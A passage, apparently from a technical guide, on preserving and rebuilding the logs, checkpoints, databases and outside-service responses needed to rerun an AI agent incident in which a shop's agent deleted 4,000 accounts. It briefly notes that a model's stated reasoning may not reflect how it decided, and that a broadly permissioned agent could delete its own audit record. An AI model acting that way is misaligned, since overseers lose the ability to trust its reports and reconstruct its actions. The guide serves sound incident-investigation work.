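Guidance from cloud providers serves purposes other than reruns, such as auditing. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends logging a fixed set of fields for each operation: a timestamp, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, the type of operation, the rationale for the decision, and the outcome. From these fields, an auditor can learn that the shop's agent deleted 4,000 accounts and what reason it gave, but a rerun also needs the request itself and the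 tool results. The stated reason is weak evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its decision.

AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, goes beyond the recommended fields by automatically recording reasoning and tool calls. AWS also warns against logging only errors, because investigators then can't reconstruct the full sequence of events. It advises operators to keep audit logs in storage that nobody can alter, which is especially sensible when an agent has broad permissions and could otherwise delete the record of what it did.

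### How long to keep the log, and whose data it contains

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers (the companies that put an agent to use) store complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation requires it. They suggest longer initial periods for agents that help with financial decisions, make purchases through a user's accounts or read material related to weapons. Public incident reports would contain only redacted extracts, but investigators could request the full logs.

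Retention periods can be short. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. AWS recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. If the shop's customers notice the deletion only when their subscriptions come up for renewal ten weeks later, a 30-day copy at the model provider is gone, and the shop's operational logs may be too. The detailed requests and responses that a rerun needs are easily mistaken for debugging data, and would then be deleted first.

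Under a zero-retention agreement, the model provider stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic both offered such agreements to approved customers in 2025, and concede that a thorough investigation may then be impossible. A deployer can still record the requests and responses that pass through its own program, but not what existed only on the provider's servers, such as reasoning that the provider did not return. A company should therefore set up its own logging before signing such an agreement.

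Complete logs conflict with privacy because they contain whatever the agent read. The shop's log would include the manager's messages and the details of thousands of customers. AWS advises operators to remove personal data before storing a log, because every later access raises a data protection concern. Chronicle also removes secrets before it saves a record.

Redaction changes the text that the model receives in a rerun. If the shop replaces every customer's name with the same placeholder, the model can no longer tell the customers apart. Giving each customer a consistent false name preserves the differences but still alters the text, and a company's false name might sound like a private person's. Passwords and access keys are safer to remove, unless the incident is about the agent leaking them. Where the law permits, the shop could keep the full record encrypted, let only a few named people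 open it, and delete it on a fixed date.

Confidentiality agreements may rule that out. Ezell and colleagues add that companies are unsure how much liability a detailed log would expose them to, which discourages them from keeping one.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some operators to keep logs. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education and law enforcement (listed in Annex III of the Act) and safety components of regulated products (Annex I). In July 2026, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of these duties. The table lists the relevant duties as the Act set them out in 2024, with current dates from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

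| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployers do the same and report serious incidents | Same dates |
| 73 | Providers report serious incidents and tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes | 2 August 2026 |

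Article 73 already formally applies, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether the duty binds anyone in practice before then. The European Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 from September to November 2025 (Freshfields, 2025), but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timeline in summer 2026.

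These duties would not guarantee a usable rerun even when they take full effect. Article 12 requires a record of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, and a log could satisfy this without containing a complete model request. The shop's agent probably isn't a high-risk system, in which case none of the four articles would require the shop to keep anything.

The Omnibus, which took effect in summer 2026, also gave the EU's AI Office the power to order an operator to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This power covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, with some exceptions, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Such an order can preserve only logs that the company actually made.

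After an incident, engineers will want to rewrite the agent's instructions or remove its permissions immediately. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before an investigation changes the system in a way that could obscure the cause, though it does not forbid repairs. Companies outside the Act's scope also have a practical reason to be careful, because engineers can no longer observe how the original agent behaved once they have changed it. These companies can first cut off the agent's access to live systems, then copy the code, configuration and data, and experiment only on the copy.

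## Checkpoints and snapshots in agent platforms

The shop's log contains the 4,000 account rows that the agent read, but not the other 56,000 rows in the table, which a rerun might query. A snapshot from the time of the run would contain all 60,000. Many agent platforms already save snapshots during a run and call them checkpoints. Some checkpoints hold only the conversation, while others hold an entire virtual machine.

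### Conversation and workflow state

The narrowest kind of checkpoint holds only what the agent's program keeps track of, such as the messages so far, intermediate results and the next step. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, uses this kind of checkpoint. Developers define an agent as a graph of nodes, each of which may call a model or a tool. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves the graph's state after every "super-step", a round in which all currently scheduled nodes run. An investigator can go back to any of these checkpoints, edit the state and let the agent continue.

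Some parts of the state accumulate values, so an edit adds to the old value instead of replacing it. If an investigator changes the billing API's answer from "inactive" to "active" in one of these parts, the model may receive both answers. Printing the next model request shows whether this happened.

LangChain calls a rerun a replay if the agent continues from an unchanged checkpoint and a fork if someone edits the state first. LangChain's *Use time travel* explains that model calls and API requests after the checkpoint happen again and may return different results. The shop's agent would therefore query the billing provider as it is today. Restoring the checkpoint also leaves files and databases as they are, so deleted accounts stay deleted. Some of the agent's own memory is missing from the checkpoint too, because LangChain recommends keeping user preferences and other long-term facts in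 a separate store.

By default, LangGraph writes the full value of every part of the state at each super-step, so it wastes space by storing a long conversation repeatedly, as a log of complete model requests does. The beta feature DeltaChannel stores only the additions. Operators can also choose when LangGraph saves. In "exit" mode it saves only when the run ends or pauses for a human, which is fast but leaves an investigator without the steps in between. In "sync" mode it finishes each save before starting the next step.

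### Files under version control

Coding agents often save files with Git, the standard program for tracking versions of source code. According to Salesforce's *Checkpoints*, for example, Agentforce creates a checkpoint in a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the developer's own, after each tool use. Investigators can then compare the files at two steps line by line. The shop could recover the step 5 version of its retention policy if the file was in the agent's workspace.

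Git doesn't save running programs or the contents of a database server. It also skips any file on its ignore list, which often includes installed packages and local settings.

### Copy-on-write file systems and database branches

Copying a large directory or database is slow because the computer duplicates every byte, even those that will never change. Copy-on-write avoids this. Suppose the accounts table occupies 1,000 blocks on a disk. A copy-on-write snapshot is at first only a list of those blocks. When the agent later changes block 7, the file system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot. The live table and the snapshot still share 999 blocks, so the snapshot takes up only one extra block of storage.

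The file systems ZFS and Btrfs work like this, and Neon, a database provider, applies the same idea to Postgres. Neon suggests saving the agent's state together with a database snapshot just before a destructive action. To rerun an incident from ten days ago, an investigator creates a branch (an isolated working copy) from the old snapshot, loads the agent's state from the same moment, and gives the agent the branch's address. The live database keeps the ten days of newer customer activity. The shop could give every rerun its own branch and let the agent delete accounts there.

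Snapshots can be very fast and use few resources. fn2's *Forking Postgres in 300ms* reports one small company's own figures of about 300 milliseconds per copy and 454 megabytes for nine copies running at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, needed more than 30 minutes for a typical disk snapshot on Amazon's servers, but a couple of seconds with a format it built to store only changed blocks. Providers may still limit the number of snapshots. Neon allows one manual snapshot on its free plan and 100 on paid plans, so a snapshot at every step of a 40-step run would reach the paid limit during the third run.

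A snapshot of files or tables still lacks process state, such as the API answers that the agent's program cached at step 12.

### Running processes

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is a Linux tool that freezes a running program and writes its memory, processor registers, open files and network connections to disk. It can later recreate the program from this saved data, including cached answers. According to *XMPIaaS* (2026), CRIU cannot save state held in hardware devices or in some parts of the operating system kernel without a plugin. It also saves only one end of a network connection, and the billing provider will have closed the other end long before the program is restored.

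A rollback has to restore files and processes to the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only the files are restored, the running program still has in memory contents that are no longer on the disk. If only the program is restored, it works on files that have changed since the checkpoint.

Terminal state is easy to overlook, but an agent that types commands depends on the current directory, the variables it has set and the jobs it has left running in the background. Columbia University's DAPLab research group has released StateFork, a common interface for saving and restoring an agent's environment. The same agent can use it with Docker containers, CRIU, virtual machines or the group's own system, Waypoint, which saves the terminal session along with files and processes.

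The group compared several of these systems on TerminalBench, a collection of command-line tasks. The agent used tree search, in which it tried an action, went back to an earlier state and tried another. As a baseline, the group ran the agent 20 times from a clean start and counted the best attempt, which solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. Tree search with Waypoint reached that level in under 10 minutes and then exceeded it. Docker, which saved only files, did about as well as the baseline. The container program Podman with CRIU saved files and memory but lost terminal state, and did worse than Docker.

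The group attributes the poor result partly to slow checkpoints and partly to agents being confused by the missing terminal state. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, but it gives investigators reason to worry that an incomplete restoration can itself change what an agent does.

### Whole virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A snapshot of one contains all of its memory, device state and processor registers, as Brooker (2022) describes for Amazon's Lambda service. The snapshot therefore covers every program running in the machine, including any database server, but the disk may need a separate copy.

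E2B rents out sandboxes, isolated computers in which agents can run commands. E2B says its snapshots save both files and memory, and that one snapshot can start many sandboxes in the same state, which suits repeated reruns. An operator can also choose to save only the files, but the sandbox then reboots and loses its running programs, according to E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*. Pausing a sandbox disconnects outside clients and takes about 4 seconds per gibibyte of memory, according to E2B, or about half a minute for a machine with 8 gibibytes.

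Dong and colleagues compared how long different methods take. The ranges below come from their overview, and the single figures are averages they measured while agents repaired software.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git working copy | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Full copy of a directory | Files | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Docker image and restart | Files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
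| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Files | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| CRIU with a file copy | Files and processes | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine | Memory and processes, without the disk | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| E2B on the researchers' own server | Files and processes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Files and processes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

### How DeltaBox saves only what has changed

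DeltaBox is so much faster because agents change little at each step. In the runs Dong and colleagues recorded, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox handles memory and files separately and then pairs them.

DeltaBox arranges files in layers, and only the top layer accepts changes. At a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and places an empty one above it. When the agent edits a file, only the affected 4-kilobyte blocks take up new space. To return to step 20, for example, DeltaBox restores the stack of layers from that step and adds an empty layer on top.

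To checkpoint memory, DeltaBox uses fork, an operating-system function that duplicates a program by copy-on-write. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen as a template and forks it again to restore the checkpoint. CRIU writes the changed memory to disk in the background, so the checkpoint survives if DeltaBox later removes the template to free memory. *TClone* (2026), a system for agents that operate a graphical desktop, also creates a working copy first and then saves it durably in the background.

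DeltaBox copies the files and the memory between the agent's actions, so the two copies match. The copying takes 10.83 milliseconds, which fits into the time the agent spends waiting for the model. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average from a template and 9.29 from disk. Managing state took 1% to 2% of total running time, compared with 39% to 51% for the systems that Dong and colleagues tested against it.

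An investigator would have to change what DeltaBox saves and which checkpoints it keeps, because it saves only the files in the task's own directory and deletes checkpoints that the search can no longer return to. It also does not undo changes outside the sandbox. If the shop's accounts table is on another server, DeltaBox would restore the agent's program but leave the 4,000 accounts deleted.

### Reversing changes on other servers

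*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) describes software meant to close this gap. The software saves files and processes with ZFS and CRIU, and routes the agent's calls to outside services through an intermediate program. For each database change, this program saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected. To roll back, the software undoes the changes in reverse order and then restores the files and processes. It blocks any call it cannot reverse. Databases are the only outside services the prototype covers, and no such method could retrieve an email that someone has already read.

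Saving after every tool call made command-line tasks 1% slower and software build tasks less than 3% slower. Full snapshots made them 20% and 59% slower, respectively. On 50 database tasks, where Planarian also had to reverse the agent's changes, the overhead was 3%.

This overhead is low enough for routine use, but Planarian's rollback is hard to use in an investigation. It reverses changes in the real database, so a rerun there would affect real customers. A separate copy of the sandbox can use the database only if the database supports branches. The consistency guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see, but the shop's customers update their accounts all day.

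Planarian also keeps the agent's conversation and adds a description of how earlier attempts ended. This helps an agent improve on its next attempt. In a rerun of the shop's incident, however, the agent would learn from the description that the deletion had gone wrong, and the investigators would be measuring the effect of that warning. They need to restore the agent-visible history from the log instead.

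### What four platforms save

| | Claude Code | LangGraph | Replit Agent | E2B full snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited files | Yes, if the agent used its editing tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files changed by shell commands | No | No | Yes, within the project | Yes |
| Databases | No | No | Development database only | Only those inside the sandbox |
| Running processes | No | No | Not listed | Yes |
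| Outside services | No | No | Not listed | No |
| When it saves | Before each user prompt | After each super-step | At milestones | On request |

Whether a checkpoint in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restore a file depends on which tool changed it. A checkpoint can restore the policy file if the agent changed it with its editing tool, but not if the agent deleted it with a shell command. Anthropic adds that rewinding usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. If an agent works for 40 steps on a single prompt, the only checkpoint for those steps dates from before step 1. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last one.

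Replit's two help pages differ on whether a rollback always restores the development database. *Checkpoints and rollbacks* describes this as an option that is off by default, while *Data recovery* describes it as part of every rollback. On both pages, rollbacks exclude the production database, which holds a published app's live data. Replit keeps a separate, continuous history of that database for seven days, unless the customer chooses another period, and can restore it to any second within that time.

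### Undoing damage and preserving evidence

Developers built most of these features for users who want to undo a mistake or resume interrupted work. Anthropic describes its checkpoints as a way to recover quickly within a session. A user restoring a project doesn't need to know what the billing API returned at step 12. No checkpoint in the table records how an outside service or a manager would have answered a different question, so investigators have to get that information elsewhere and build stubs from it.

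The timing of checkpoints also suits recovery. Replit's agent saves one after it completes a feature or tests a stable state, and before it tries to fix a critical error. These are good points to return to, but the agent may have made the bad decision between two of them.

Restoring a snapshot can destroy evidence. Replit's recovery replaces the live production data with the older version, and users can then restore an even older version but not return to a newer one. If the shop restored its accounts table this way, it would recover its customer records but lose the table as the agent had left it, along with any changes since. The shop should first copy the damaged database, or restore the old version to a separate branch. If nobody saved a usable snapshot, investigators have to rebuild the earlier state from backups and logs.

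### How often to save

A snapshot after every step gives investigators the most choice about where to restart. If the platform saves only every tenth step, investigators who want to restart at step 39 have to restore step 30 and repeat the recorded actions from there. This works for edits to local files, but not for a call to a billing provider whose outage has since ended, unless a stub returns the recorded response.

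Saving only before irreversible actions requires fewer snapshots, but someone has to list those actions in advance. That is easy for a tool named "delete_accounts" but hard for a shell, which lets an agent do almost anything. If the agent deletes the accounts at step 40, a snapshot taken just before then is also too late to test whether it had already decided to do so at step 25.

Storage costs can be estimated in advance. Assume that the shop's agent runs in a virtual machine with 8 gigabytes of memory, all in use, and 20 gigabytes of files, and that the shop saves it after each of 40 steps. Full copies would take

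40 × (8 + 20) = 1,120 GB

If the shop saves one full copy and then only the changes, at the rates Dong and colleagues measured, it needs

28 + 39 × (0.122 × 8 + 0.00005 × 20) ≈ 66 GB

Nearly all of the growth comes from memory. If the shop did 100 runs a day and kept the data for 30 days, it would store about 138 terabytes of memory images. The file changes from all 3,000 runs would take up about 120 gigabytes, plus 20 gigabytes for the original files that the runs share. These rates come from agents that repaired software, and an agent that rewrites large tables would change far more of the disk.

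The shop could save less often by skipping the checkpoint after steps that only read data. In one set of runs by Dong and colleagues, 77% of checkpoints followed such steps, and DeltaBox can skip these checkpoints and repeat the reads when it restores. Repeating a read is safe for files that only the agent can change, but not for the accounts table, because a customer might have changed a row between two of the agent's queries.

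Given these figures, the shop could reasonably save the conversation and any file changes at every step, and a full memory image only before tool calls it knows are dangerous. One image per run would take 24 terabytes over the 30 days. A continuous database history can replace separate snapshots of the accounts table if the log records the exact time of each step and the investigation begins before the history expires.

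## Rebuilding databases and file systems as they stood

Repairing the accounts table immediately would overwrite evidence. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal operations. The shop can avoid most of this conflict by resuming service on a new server and leaving the damaged one unchanged.

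### Preserving the evidence

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise administrators to collect evidence before analysing it and to start with whatever disappears soonest. Their order begins with processor registers and memory, continues with temporary files and disks, and puts logs on other machines and archived backups near the end. They wrote for security breaches, long before companies ran agents in rented sandboxes. A sandbox may vanish minutes after the run ends and a hosted log may expire within a week, so the shop should first switch off automatic deletion everywhere. It can then proceed in this order:

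1. Take away the agent's access to live systems but leave its machine running. A shutdown would erase the API answers that the program cached at step 12.
2. Save the memory of the agent's program.
3. Copy temporary files, the agent's workspace and the database's files, including its most recent change log.
4. Export the logs that other servers and companies hold.
5. Compute a checksum for each copy (a short value that reveals later alterations), and run all experiments on a second copy.

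Reading a file can alter the evidence, because many file systems record when a file was last opened. Investigators should write down who made each copy and when. NIST treats incident data as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution.

### Fixing the target moment

The shop's agent queried the billing API at 09:14 UTC and then waited hours for the manager's reply. It sent the deletion at 14:02:08.5 by its own clock. To restart just before the deletion, investigators need the corresponding time on the database server, whose clock may be wrong.

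Brezinski and Killalea recommend recording how far each machine's clock is from UTC, and whether its timestamps are in UTC or local time. If nobody did so before someone corrected the clocks, investigators can estimate the difference from an event that appears in both logs. Suppose the agent sent a query at 14:01:40.0 and received the answer at 14:01:40.2, while the database logged the query at 14:01:42.1. The database must have handled the query between those two moments, so its lead over the agent's clock, θ, satisfies

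t_logged − t_received ≤ θ ≤ t_logged − t_sent

which gives a lead of between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. The deletion therefore reached the database no earlier than 14:02:10.4 by the database's clock, and 14:02:10 is a safe target. If the database's clock had been two seconds slow instead, the agent's own timestamp would have led investigators to a table from which the accounts were already missing.

### Recovering a database to a point in time

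Suppose the shop uses PostgreSQL, a common database system. PostgreSQL writes every change to a write-ahead log so that it can repair its data files after a crash. According to PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, administrators can combine this log with a base backup, a copy of the database's files, to restore any moment since that backup finished. On a separate machine, investigators would do the following:

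1. Restore the newest base backup that finished before the target. A backup that ran from 14:00 to 14:20 is no use for 14:02:10.
2. Supply the archived log, along with any log files that only the damaged server still has.
3. Set the target time and start the server with ordinary users locked out. It repeats the logged changes in order and stops at the target.
4. Inspect the result, and start again from the backup if the moment is wrong.

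The second step matters because PostgreSQL normally archives each 16-megabyte log file only once it is full. When there are few writes, the log of the minutes before the deletion may exist only on the damaged server. Administrators can set a time limit after which PostgreSQL archives an unfinished file, and a minute or so is reasonable, according to its documentation.

Investigators can recover the wrong state if engineers have already restored the database. After each point-in-time recovery, PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline", a separate branch of the log, and by default the next recovery follows the latest one. Suppose the engineers restored the live database to 14:01:00 and reopened the shop at 15:30. An investigator who later asks for 14:02:10 without naming the original timeline gets the state at 14:01:00, because the new timeline contains no changes between then and 15:30. That state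 lacks any changes originally made in the next 70 seconds, which could include a customer's payment.

The method restores all databases on a server together, and it cannot start from an ordinary export made with pg_dump. Investigators also need the server's configuration files, which the method leaves out, because these settings include the time zone in which dates appear and the time limit for queries. Investigators should start a fresh server, since one that is already running may ignore the restored files and keep returning cached data, as happened to Pakhomov and Nijkamp.

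### What row histories and audit tables add

Point-in-time recovery restores the whole database to one moment, but the shop's agent read it at many moments over five hours. Some databases can keep a row history, which stores every version of a row and the period when it was valid. Investigators can then see what a query would have returned at 09:20 and at 13:50 without two full recoveries.

A row history also records the changes that other people made during the run. If a rerun starts at step 12 with a copy of the database as it stood at 09:14, the copy won't include the account updates customers made later unless someone applies them at the right times.

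An audit table records who made each change, so investigators can separate the agent's changes from a customer's. A trigger, a small routine that the database runs whenever a row changes, usually fills the table. If the table also stores transaction numbers, investigators can stop the recovery at a particular transaction instead of relying on clocks. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, transaction numbers are hard to use as recovery targets without such a record, because no tool identifies the right one accurately. The agent's program could also avoid the clock problem by creating a named restore point before every dangerous call.

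Both kinds of record cover only the tables they were set up for, and triggers can miss changes. In PostgreSQL, emptying a table with TRUNCATE does not fire triggers written for row deletions. Timestamps can also mislead, because PostgreSQL's usual time function returns the time the transaction started. A change stamped 14:02:05 may have become visible to other sessions only at 14:02:12, after the agent had acted.

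### Files and installed packages

Companies often take scheduled snapshots of whole disk volumes. Investigators can restore the last snapshot before the target time, then use the agent's log to add changes made between the two. A volume snapshot contains only what had reached the disk, so it may lack text that a program had accepted but not yet saved.

Git keeps the exact contents of files at every commit, and it keeps commits that the agent discarded for some weeks. It doesn't keep uncommitted edits or untracked files, which were never added to the repository, so investigators should copy the whole working directory before anyone runs a clean-up command that deletes untracked files. Git also doesn't store modification times. All the files look new after a fresh checkout, so an agent that opens the most recently changed policy file may open a different one than it did during the incident.

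If no copy of the file system survives, investigators can rebuild part of it from the recorded edits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes software that parses every edit call in a trajectory and applies it to the file contents in memory. The software also handles undo commands and Git commands that reset files, but it does not run arbitrary shell or Python commands, so any file that such a command changed will be wrong from that step on.

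Package versions may also have changed, so an instruction to install "version 2 or later" of a library may fetch a different release from the one the agent used. A lock file lists the exact versions, and some package managers can ignore everything published after a given date. A stored container image is safer if investigators identify it by its checksum, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image.

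When investigators repair the environment by hand, it may work only because of a cached package, a temporary setting or a command that nobody wrote down. *HerAgent* (2026), which automates the setup of programming projects, exposes these hidden dependencies by repeating the finished setup in a clean container.

### Restoring all stores to one consistent moment

Suppose a customer uploads a receipt. The shop's website saves the file at 14:01:20 and a second later adds a row with the file's location to the database. Investigators restore the database to 14:02:10, but the latest snapshot of the file store dates from 14:00:00, so the row points to a file that the snapshot doesn't contain.

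Unlike in the original run, the agent in the rerun checks this customer's documents before deleting anything, and it gets the message "file not found". It might take the broken link as further evidence that the account is abandoned and delete the account, or it might stop and report a damaged database. If it had checked on the day of the incident, it would have found a receipt and perhaps realised that the API was wrong. Whatever it does in the rerun, investigators would be counting a reaction to their own mistake as evidence about the agent.

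Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, analysed this problem for computers that exchange messages and have no common clock. In their example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If the first process is recorded before it sends the token and the connection is recorded afterwards, the combined record contains two tokens. If the times are reversed, the record contains none, and the system can never be in either state.

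Chandy and Lamport give conditions for a consistent record. One of them is

n ≥ m

where n is the number of messages the sender had sent over a connection by the time of its record, and m the number the receiver had received by the time of its own. The receipt can be treated as a message from the file store to the database. The restored file store has not yet sent it (n = 0) and the restored database has already received it (m = 1), so the pair is inconsistent. Put simply, a copy that contains a consequence must also contain its cause.

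Their algorithm prevents such errors while a system is running. Each process records its state and then sends a marker over every outgoing connection before sending any other message. A process that receives its first marker records its state before it accepts anything that follows on that connection. The shop had nothing like this, but it can still use the condition to check its copies.

Investigators can restore both stores to 14:00:00 and apply the last two minutes of logged changes to each. They can also keep the database at 14:02:10 and copy the missing receipt from the live file store, if its checksum or upload record confirms that it hasn't changed since. The second repair is quicker, but they have to compare the database rows with the restored file store to find every missing file. Links that were already broken on the day of the incident should stay broken, because the original agent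 could have run into them too.

The combined state may never have existed at any single instant. Chandy and Lamport prove that this can be true of the state their algorithm records, but that the system could have reached that state from the one in which recording began, and could have gone from it to the one in which recording ended. Such a state is usually good enough for estimating a rate of harm. To establish what the agent saw at 14:02:08, investigators should rely on the agent's boundary records.

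### Restoring a snapshot or re-executing the prefix

Investigators can also re-execute the recorded steps from the start of the run up to the point they want to examine, as *ReplayRCA* did. The programs then rebuild their files, memory and cached data together, so these are consistent with one another.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared the two methods on 24 states of a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Every state rebuilt from the prefix with the original random seed behaved like the original run. Snapshots with byte-identical contents behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 at a 20% failure rate. These differences disappeared when the position of the random-number generator was also restored. Re-execution did well here because the seed was known and nothing outside the simulation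 could change, which is rarely true of a company's live systems.

More goes wrong with real software. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 recorded programming runs replayed exactly. In the other 24, the median step of the first mismatch was 17. The mismatch was almost always in a command's printed output, such as a random token or a list in arbitrary order, while the files still matched. The study dropped these runs because continuing from a different state would measure a different history. An incident investigator can't drop their only run. If a later recorded command uses a random name that an earlier one printed, the investigator may have to substitute the name printed during the replay, and should report the substitution.

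Re-execution also fails when it starts from a different state than the original run did. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tests how agents that operate phones recover from errors. Repeating the recorded actions reproduced 65 of its 80 error states, and the experimenters had to rebuild snapshots by hand for the other 15. A main reason was that earlier tasks had changed the order of recently used apps, so the same action could have a different result.

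| | Restoring a snapshot | Re-executing the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A copy from the right moment | The starting state and a complete record of actions |
| Process state | Only if the snapshot includes memory | Rebuilt, if the programs respond as before |
| Changes made by other people | Included | Missing unless investigators apply them separately |
| Calls to outside services | Not repeated | Repeated unless stubs answer them |
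| Common failures | Missing memory, stores from different moments | Random values, the current time, new package versions, traces of earlier work |

If the original starting state is lost, investigators can try to infer it. *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses AI agents to rebuild a workspace from a recorded run, repeat its tool calls and correct the workspace where the results differ. When the agents find that a package is missing, they add it to both the starting state and the current one, because the original agent had it from the start. The software averages its comparisons into a replay score. A run in which 39 of 40 calls match scores 0.975, even if the one mismatch is the query for inactive accounts. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether files that the original agent never opened were rebuilt correctly.

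A snapshot is better for the shop's accounts table because customers changed it during the run. Re-execution suits the agent's own sandbox if stubs return the recorded API answers. The system in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which trains a model on office tasks, accepts either method but rejects a rebuilt state if dependencies are missing, the environment has drifted or its fingerprint doesn't match. It also rejects a reconstruction if repeating it changes the result. An investigator can test for this by rebuilding the state twice and comparing the copies.

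### Clocks and credentials

Some queries use the current date, so the copy's clock has to start at the target moment. It should then run at normal speed, because a stopped clock breaks timeouts. Some tools give a single program a false time, but they don't affect a database on another machine, so every machine in the copy needs its clock set the same way, with automatic time correction switched off. If the scaffolding inserts the date into the model's instructions, it has to use this clock too.

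Setting a program's clock back can break its connection to a hosted model. Secure connections rely on certificates with a start date, and a program whose clock is set to July will reject a certificate issued in September. A separate gateway with the correct time can make the model calls for the program.

The agent's original login may have expired, or the shop may have revoked it after the incident. The rerun would then fail with "unauthorized" at a step where the original agent got data. Renewing the real login would give the agent access to live systems again, so investigators should instead create credentials that work only inside the copy. If the agent read an access key as text, the copy should contain the same text and its stubs should accept that key.

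### Isolating the copy

Investigators should isolate the copy before starting any restored program, since a restored database can contain unfinished work. If the shop keeps outgoing emails in a table until a program sends them, the copy contains every email that was waiting at 14:02:10. Starting that program would send them to customers a second time. Scheduled payments and nightly clean-up jobs could also run again.

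The safest network rule blocks everything except the model gateway and the stubs. Restored settings files will still contain the live database's address, and this rule blocks the connection even if investigators forget to edit one of them. Before the first rerun, investigators should confirm that harmless requests from inside the copy to the live database, the mail server and the payment provider all fail. Services the agent is likely to use also need stubs, because otherwise the agent in the rerun would get a network error that the original agent never saw.

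Recovery can damage live data. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, replaying a logged command that created a tablespace (a storage area at a fixed location) on the same machine overwrites the original tablespace's contents. If the copy uses the live server's configuration, both servers can also end up archiving their logs to the same directory, which they must not do. Restoring a Neon database in place keeps its address, so the live shop would start using the old data unless investigators ask for a separate branch.

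### Masking personal data

The restored tables raise the same privacy problem as the log, and the shop may have to mask them before a rerun. Masking can change the results of database queries. If it replaces payment dates with random ones, different customers count as inactive. If it gives a customer one false number in the accounts table and another in the payments table, a query that combines the two finds no payments for that customer.

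The substitutions also have to match the files and the history the agent sees. Otherwise, the agent reads about one customer in its history and finds another under the same account. Obvious test data, such as a thousand addresses at example.com, may lead the model to treat the situation as an exercise and delete data more freely than it would with real customers.

Replacing each value consistently across every store and the history avoids contradictions. Dates should either stay as they are or all shift by the same amount, together with the copy's clock. Where the law permits, investigators can also do a few reruns on the original data under restricted access and compare the deletion rate with that on the masked copy. A large difference would mean that masking affects the agent's decision, so the masked reruns cannot be used to explain the incident.

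## Restoring web pages and third-party API responses

The shop can rebuild its accounts table because it owns the database and the change log. It has no backup of the billing provider's help page or API, and the provider can change either without notice. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) found that over 75% of the web pages it checked had changed in content since scholarly papers referenced them. Incident investigators usually start sooner than scholars following up old references, so they should find fewer changes, but a provider has good reason to rewrite its help page right after an outage.

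Responses also depend on who requests them, from where, and when. The help page might describe the shop's own billing plan to a logged-in visitor, show prices in the local currency, and display a warning banner only while the outage lasts. An investigator who opens it a week later from another country, without logging in, may see a page that differs in all three respects.

The shop has five possible sources for the missing responses, listed here from strongest to weakest.

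| Source | What it can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own recorded traffic | The exact responses the agent's program received | Covers only the requests the agent made |
| The provider's logs | Answers about other customers, and the cause of the fault | The provider decides what to keep and share |
| A web archive | Public pages from around the right date | Parts may be missing or come from other dates |
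| The provider's test environment | Correct formats and error messages | Invented customers, today's software and no outage |
| A simulated service | An answer to any request | The answer may be wrong |

### Recorded traffic

A stored request and its response are enough to replay an API call. A web page is more complicated because it has many files, and its scripts may fetch more data when a visitor clicks. If the shop logged only the text that the browsing tool passed to the model, a stub can return that text again, but the agent can't open a menu or follow a link. A WARC (Web ARChive) file stores the page's text, scripts, images and network headers, so a browser can run the page again.

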